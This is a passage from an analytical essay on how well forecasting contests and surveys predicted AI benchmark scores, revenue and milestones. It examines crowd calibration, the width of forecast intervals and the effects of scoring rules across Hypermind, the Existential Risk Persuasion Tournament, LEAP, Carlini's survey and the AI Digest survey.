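Hypermind also hosted a smaller contest for Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviews the questions he commissioned in 2021 on the best scores AI systems would reach each June from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams). Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for the four years, or about $20 per person per question with 60 to 70 participants. Hypermind divided the money by a rule that Steinhardt called "close to" proper.

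| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Image recognition under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The outcomes for MATH and MMLU fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. The other two fell inside, though towards the edges. A single paper, published on the day the MATH question resolved, raised the record from 7% to 50%. If it had come out a day later, the crowd's forecast would have been too high instead of far too low.

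In June 2023 the record on MMLU was 86.4%, again far outside Hypermind's distribution, whose median had been 72.5% the summer before. The record on MATH was 69.6%, and Hypermind did better than Metaculus on that question because its distribution was narrower and still contained the outcome. Steinhardt had published his own forecasts in July 2022. The outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, and the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. He counts both as well calibrated, though two outcomes are very weak evidence of calibration.

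Part of the trouble on Hypermind was that the tool for entering forecasts limited how wide a distribution could be. If an entrant's honest range is 1 to 256 hours and the widest curve allowed covers 4 to 64, they can't submit their honest range under any scoring rule. They submit the same curve as someone who is half as unsure. A participant who commented on Steinhardt's review recalled that the limit had "massively constrained" some predictions.

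The limit can't have been the only problem. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters who used a different tool without such limits, to forecast what the MATH record would be in 2026. They gave about a 25% chance that it would be above 50.3% by then, but it reached that level in 2022. Eli Lifland, who had entered the Hypermind contest and complained about its tool, thought the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even if he had been free to draw any curve.

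### Superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-stage tournament on risks to humanity with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The institute designed the rewards to favour both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For the long-run questions, it used reciprocal scoring instead of scoring forecasts against outcomes.

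The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analysed the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred. One question was about the year AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

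| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these are the chances that each group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened, a calibrated forecaster's numbers should average about 50% over many independent questions. Both groups averaged well below that, so both expected slower progress. But only one of the eight numbers is below 5%, so the other seven outcomes would have fallen inside a 90% interval. On this reading, the main fault was that both groups centred their distributions too low. The superforecasters' distributions were also too narrow to make up for it.

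The four questions all depend on the abilities of large language models, so they amount to little more than one surprise. The forecasters also weren't cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost about $7.50.

In August 2023, while the benchmark questions for 2024 were still open, Steinhardt compared these forecasts with the current Metaculus forecast, which had a year's more information. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU record would pass the superforecasters' 95% quantile and a 30% chance that it would pass the experts'. For MATH the chances were 25% and 15%. The experts looked better because their medians were higher, even though the gap between their median and their 95% quantile was smaller. Steinhardt's median for MATH was almost the same as the experts', 80.7% against 80%,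 but his 95% quantile was 97.5% instead of 95%, which cut the chance of exceeding it from 15% to 7%. He attributed this difference to having practised calibration.

The two groups were almost equally accurate over the 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Forecasters who allow for change score worse on such questions, so total accuracy may favour people who allow for too little change on AI.

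### LEAP and the missing tails

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. LEAP uses the Brier score, quantile loss and squared error for different kinds of question, and normalises the scores to combine them. Its organisers have warned against large prizes for the top few forecasters.

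For numerical questions, LEAP asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. Quantile loss gives experts a reason to report these three honestly, but half of their probability lies outside the 25% and 75% quantiles, and neither the answer nor the score depends on how they spread it. The entrant in the running example would state 9, 16 and 28 hours. A forecaster with much heavier tails, such as those of a Cauchy distribution, could state the same three numbers and would then get the same score whatever happens. Yet the entrant sees a 5% chance of more than 64 hours and a 1 in 2,000 chance of more than 256, while the other forecaster sees chances of 12% and 1 in 16.

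LEAP's forecasts are hard to use when planning for extremes. Murphy and colleagues report, for instance, that the median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030 and gives a 75% chance of at least 9%. These figures don't show whether the expert thinks 60% is barely conceivable or fairly likely. The institute's published pooled distributions do have tails, but the shape of those tails depends on assumptions made when fitting a curve to three points.

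#### What disagreement implies about width

Experts' disagreement gives some information about their ranges before any question resolves. Let mᵢ be the centre of expert i's belief, m̄ the average of those centres and x the outcome. Then, averaging over experts,

average of (mᵢ − x)² = average of (mᵢ − m̄)² + (m̄ − x)².

The left side is the experts' average squared error. If the experts are right about how uncertain they are, this error should match the average variance of their own distributions over many questions. The first term on the right measures how much the experts disagree, and the second is the squared error of the group's average.

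Murphy and colleagues find that experts' own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the total variation in their forecasts and disagreement between them for 51%. Given these figures, the experts' ranges would be about right only if the group's average were almost exactly correct on every question. If the squared error of the group's average were typically half as large as the disagreement term, the experts' average squared error would be 51 + 25.5 = 76.5, compared with a stated variance of 49, and their ranges would need to be about 25% wider.

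The 49% is a rough estimate. It depends on the fitted curves, because three quantiles don't determine a variance, and it averages over very different questions. But the direction of the result is probably right, because groups of forecasters do make shared errors about AI.

#### A forecast overtaken in weeks

In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. A system's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, which the running example uses. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

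In under three weeks, the record had covered almost nine-tenths of the rise, measured in doublings, that the median expert expected by December. The median could still prove right, since progress can come in jumps followed by long pauses. But the record can't fall unless METR revises its estimates, so the May figure sets a floor for the answer. An expert with a median of 3.4 hours may have had close to half their probability below that floor. If their 25% quantile was below 3.1 hours, the answer could no longer be that low without a revision.

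The experts' answers to a related question are hard to reconcile with these. Asked when the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours, the median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, as does going from 3.4 to 8. The experts' medians imply that the first step takes the last eight months of 2026 and the second takes about three more years. The medians may come from different people, and some may have expected a slowdown. People asked for a date far ahead may also not work out what growth rate it implies. In that case, the form of the question shifted the forecasts by years, more than most of the scoring faults described earlier could.

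### Ranges that can't all be right

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) invited readers of his website to answer about 30 questions, giving a 90% interval for half of them. Readers could answer as many as they liked, and he promised to email them a reminder of their forecasts every January from 2026 to 2030. There was no prize, so they had no reason to misstate their forecasts to win one.

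One question was about how the best AI system would do in a well-known programming contest. Readers gave a range that they were supposed to be 90% sure would contain the percentage of human participants the system beat. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, plotted the answers and found that at least half of the ranges will be wrong whatever the result. Readers could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving 0 to 100. Someone who thought every percentage equally likely should have given 5 to 95.

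This test doesn't require knowing the outcome and makes no assumption about the shape of anyone's belief. If the readers' ranges really had a 90% chance of containing the answer, then on average 90% of them would contain it. That is impossible when no value falls inside more than 50% of them. Coverage on a single question can be low because of bad luck, but here it would be low for every possible outcome.

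Carlini says readers were consistently overconfident across all the questions, whether they expect very fast progress or think AI is a fad. His questions concern 2027 and 2030, so coverage can't be measured until then, and it may well be lower than the upper limit he found. When he wrote, he thought OpenAI's recent o3 model would probably beat more than 90% of participants.

The result is consistent with Yaniv and Foster's finding that people prefer informative ranges to accurate ones. Among AI forecasts, it is also the clearest case of narrow ranges that no prize or penalty can explain.

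### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest survey for 2025 appeared to produce much better ranges. Its 421 forecasters came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. They gave a best guess for each quantity and could add an 80% interval. Epoch AI reports how many of the valid intervals contained the outcome.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Valid intervals | Contained the outcome |
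|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 146 | 87% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 149 | 87% |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 127 | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 132 | 77% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 111 | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 130 | 70% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 111 | 58% |

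Across all seven questions, about 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the stated 80%. In the psychology experiments, 80% intervals contained the truth only 39% to 57% of the time. AI Digest's forecasters may be better at setting intervals, since many follow the field closely and some have strong forecasting records. But there are several reasons to doubt that the coverage reflects well-judged widths.

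Only 35% to 39% of the people who answered each question gave a valid interval. Those who did had probably thought more about how wrong they might be, and we don't know what intervals the others would have given.

The outcomes also landed close to the middle of the crowd's forecasts on several questions, where even narrow ranges would contain them. The median forecast on RE-Bench was nearly exact, so the 87% coverage there reflects where people centred their ranges more than how wide they made them. Revenue and Cybench were harder tests because the crowd's median was well off, and coverage fell to 58% for revenue and 70% for Cybench.

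Even those figures are respectable given how large the surprises were. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, yet more than half of the ranges extended that far. The survey had shown forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an outdated number for OpenAI. Epoch AI calculates that it should have been $6.4 billion, and that revenue then grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many forecasters had expected it to double or triple. Tripling the old figure gives $14 billion, so the starting figure probably explains part of the misses. Public concern rose a little, an outcome that was easy to include because forecasters who expected a rise could still start their ranges near the existing level.

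#### One outcome, a hundred intervals

All 146 intervals on a question share one outcome, and a different outcome would have changed many hits into misses at once. The coverage therefore can't be treated as accurate to within a few percentage points, as it could be if each interval had its own outcome.

The share of forecasters' 80% intervals that contain the outcome depends heavily on where the outcome falls, even when the forecasters and their ranges stay the same. Suppose a crowd's members disagree about as much as LEAP's experts do, so that disagreement makes up 51% of the total variation, and that both their beliefs and their disagreement are bell-shaped. If the outcome falls exactly at the crowd's centre, 79% of the intervals contain it. That share drops to 59% when the outcome is one standard deviation of the disagreement from the centre, and to 23% at two.

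The survey therefore offers about seven tests of calibration, not 906. Even seven overstates the number of independent tests, because the five benchmarks all depend on the same few models.

The FrontierMath forecasts show the effect of disagreement. The crowd's median was within a percentage point of the outcome, but almost a quarter of the intervals missed it. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the record on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was well below the eventual outcome among people who answered before the announcement and slightly above it among those who answered later. Some intervals in each group were too narrow to include the outcome.

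The 86% coverage figure for OSWorld is also uncertain because Epoch AI may have calculated it before the organisers corrected the outcome. If so, the true figure is probably lower, because the correction moved the outcome further from the median forecast.

A few forecasters predicted impossible scores on RE-Bench. The maximum score averages 1.82 across the benchmark's seven tasks, and some best guesses were higher. A range can be wide for reasons unrelated to the forecaster's actual uncertainty, and it still counts fully toward coverage if it contains the outcome.

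#### The leaderboard

Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved. Because he also took part, he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, according to the AI Futures Project. Neither its announcement nor Epoch AI's analysis gives the scoring formula. The published scores run from about −6 to 2, with averages close to zero, so the method probably compares each forecaster with the others. The wider negative range suggests that a bad forecast could lower a score far more than a good one could raise it.

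It is less clear whether the intervals counted towards the score. The 2025 leaderboard ranked 413 people, and at most 149 of them gave a valid interval on any question. Either the score used only the best guesses, or the organisers had to fill in a range for everyone who left it out. In the first case, forecasters had no incentive to give accurate intervals, as with Carlini's. In the second, forecasters who were more uncertain than the default range implied had a reason to enter their own, while those happy with the default did not, so the submitted ranges could be wider than typical.

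The 2026 edition, which closed to entries on January 25, again let people choose which questions to answer. Its announcement covers the topics but not the scoring.

The survey also included yes/no questions, which don't involve scoring ranges. The median forecasts were 60% that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Those medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time, but three related ratings set by one company are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

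#### Pairs of milestones

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third on the 2025 leaderboard, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Her median forecast for annualised revenue in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20% quantile of $60 billion and an 80% quantile of $300 billion. The 80% quantile is almost three times the median, so the range would cover a repeat of the 2025 revenue surprise.

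She also tried giving ranges for abilities that have no natural unit. In January 2026 she named two tasks in each of five areas, an easier one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Each pair works like a 60% interval, and progress falls within it if AI does the easier task but not the harder one.

Planned Obsolescence (2026) assesses progress as of August 13. In game play, AI had finished a Pokémon game but wasn't yet close to a top player at a newer strategy game, so progress was inside the forecast interval. Game design looked similar. In mathematics, AI had solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad. Planned Obsolescence counts the harder test as passed "in spirit" too, because AI had proved new results, although people disputed whether it could write them up as a publishable paper. It was unclear whether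 AI could organise a child's birthday party, and a wedding was far off. For video, Planned Obsolescence reports no known example that met even the easier standard, but suggests that both standards might be met by December.

She concluded that she had set the two video tasks too close together. This mistake is hard to avoid with this format because nobody can measure the distance between a coherent four-minute film and a festival-quality ten-minute one. A forecaster can therefore get the width of such an interval wrong even if they judged their own uncertainty correctly. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

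### Separating the rule from everything else

None of these organisers randomly assigned forecasters to different scoring rules, so it is very hard to tell how the rules affected the ranges. The closest thing to a comparison is the MMLU question for June 2023, which Hypermind and Metaculus both ran. The outcome fell well within the Metaculus crowd's distribution but far outside Hypermind's, even though Hypermind's forecasts closed a month later and its entrants could have read Steinhardt's argument that their median was too low.

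The two platforms had different crowds as well as different rewards, and Hypermind's tool had limited the width of forecasts the year before. The participant who recalled that limit thought Hypermind's traders were less well informed, and suspected that showing the current record on the screen drew people's forecasts down towards it. He also wondered whether some forecasts had not been updated since the previous year. Any of these could make a distribution too low or too narrow, even under a proper scoring rule.

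The two unpaid surveys are hard to compare for the same reason. On one question, at most half of the 90% intervals from Carlini's readers could contain the answer, while the 80% intervals from AI Digest's forecasters contained it 77% of the time. Carlini asked everyone who answered for a range and looked two to five years ahead, whereas AI Digest made the range optional, looked one year ahead and showed people the current values. Neither survey offered money, so coverage can differ widely for reasons other than a prize.
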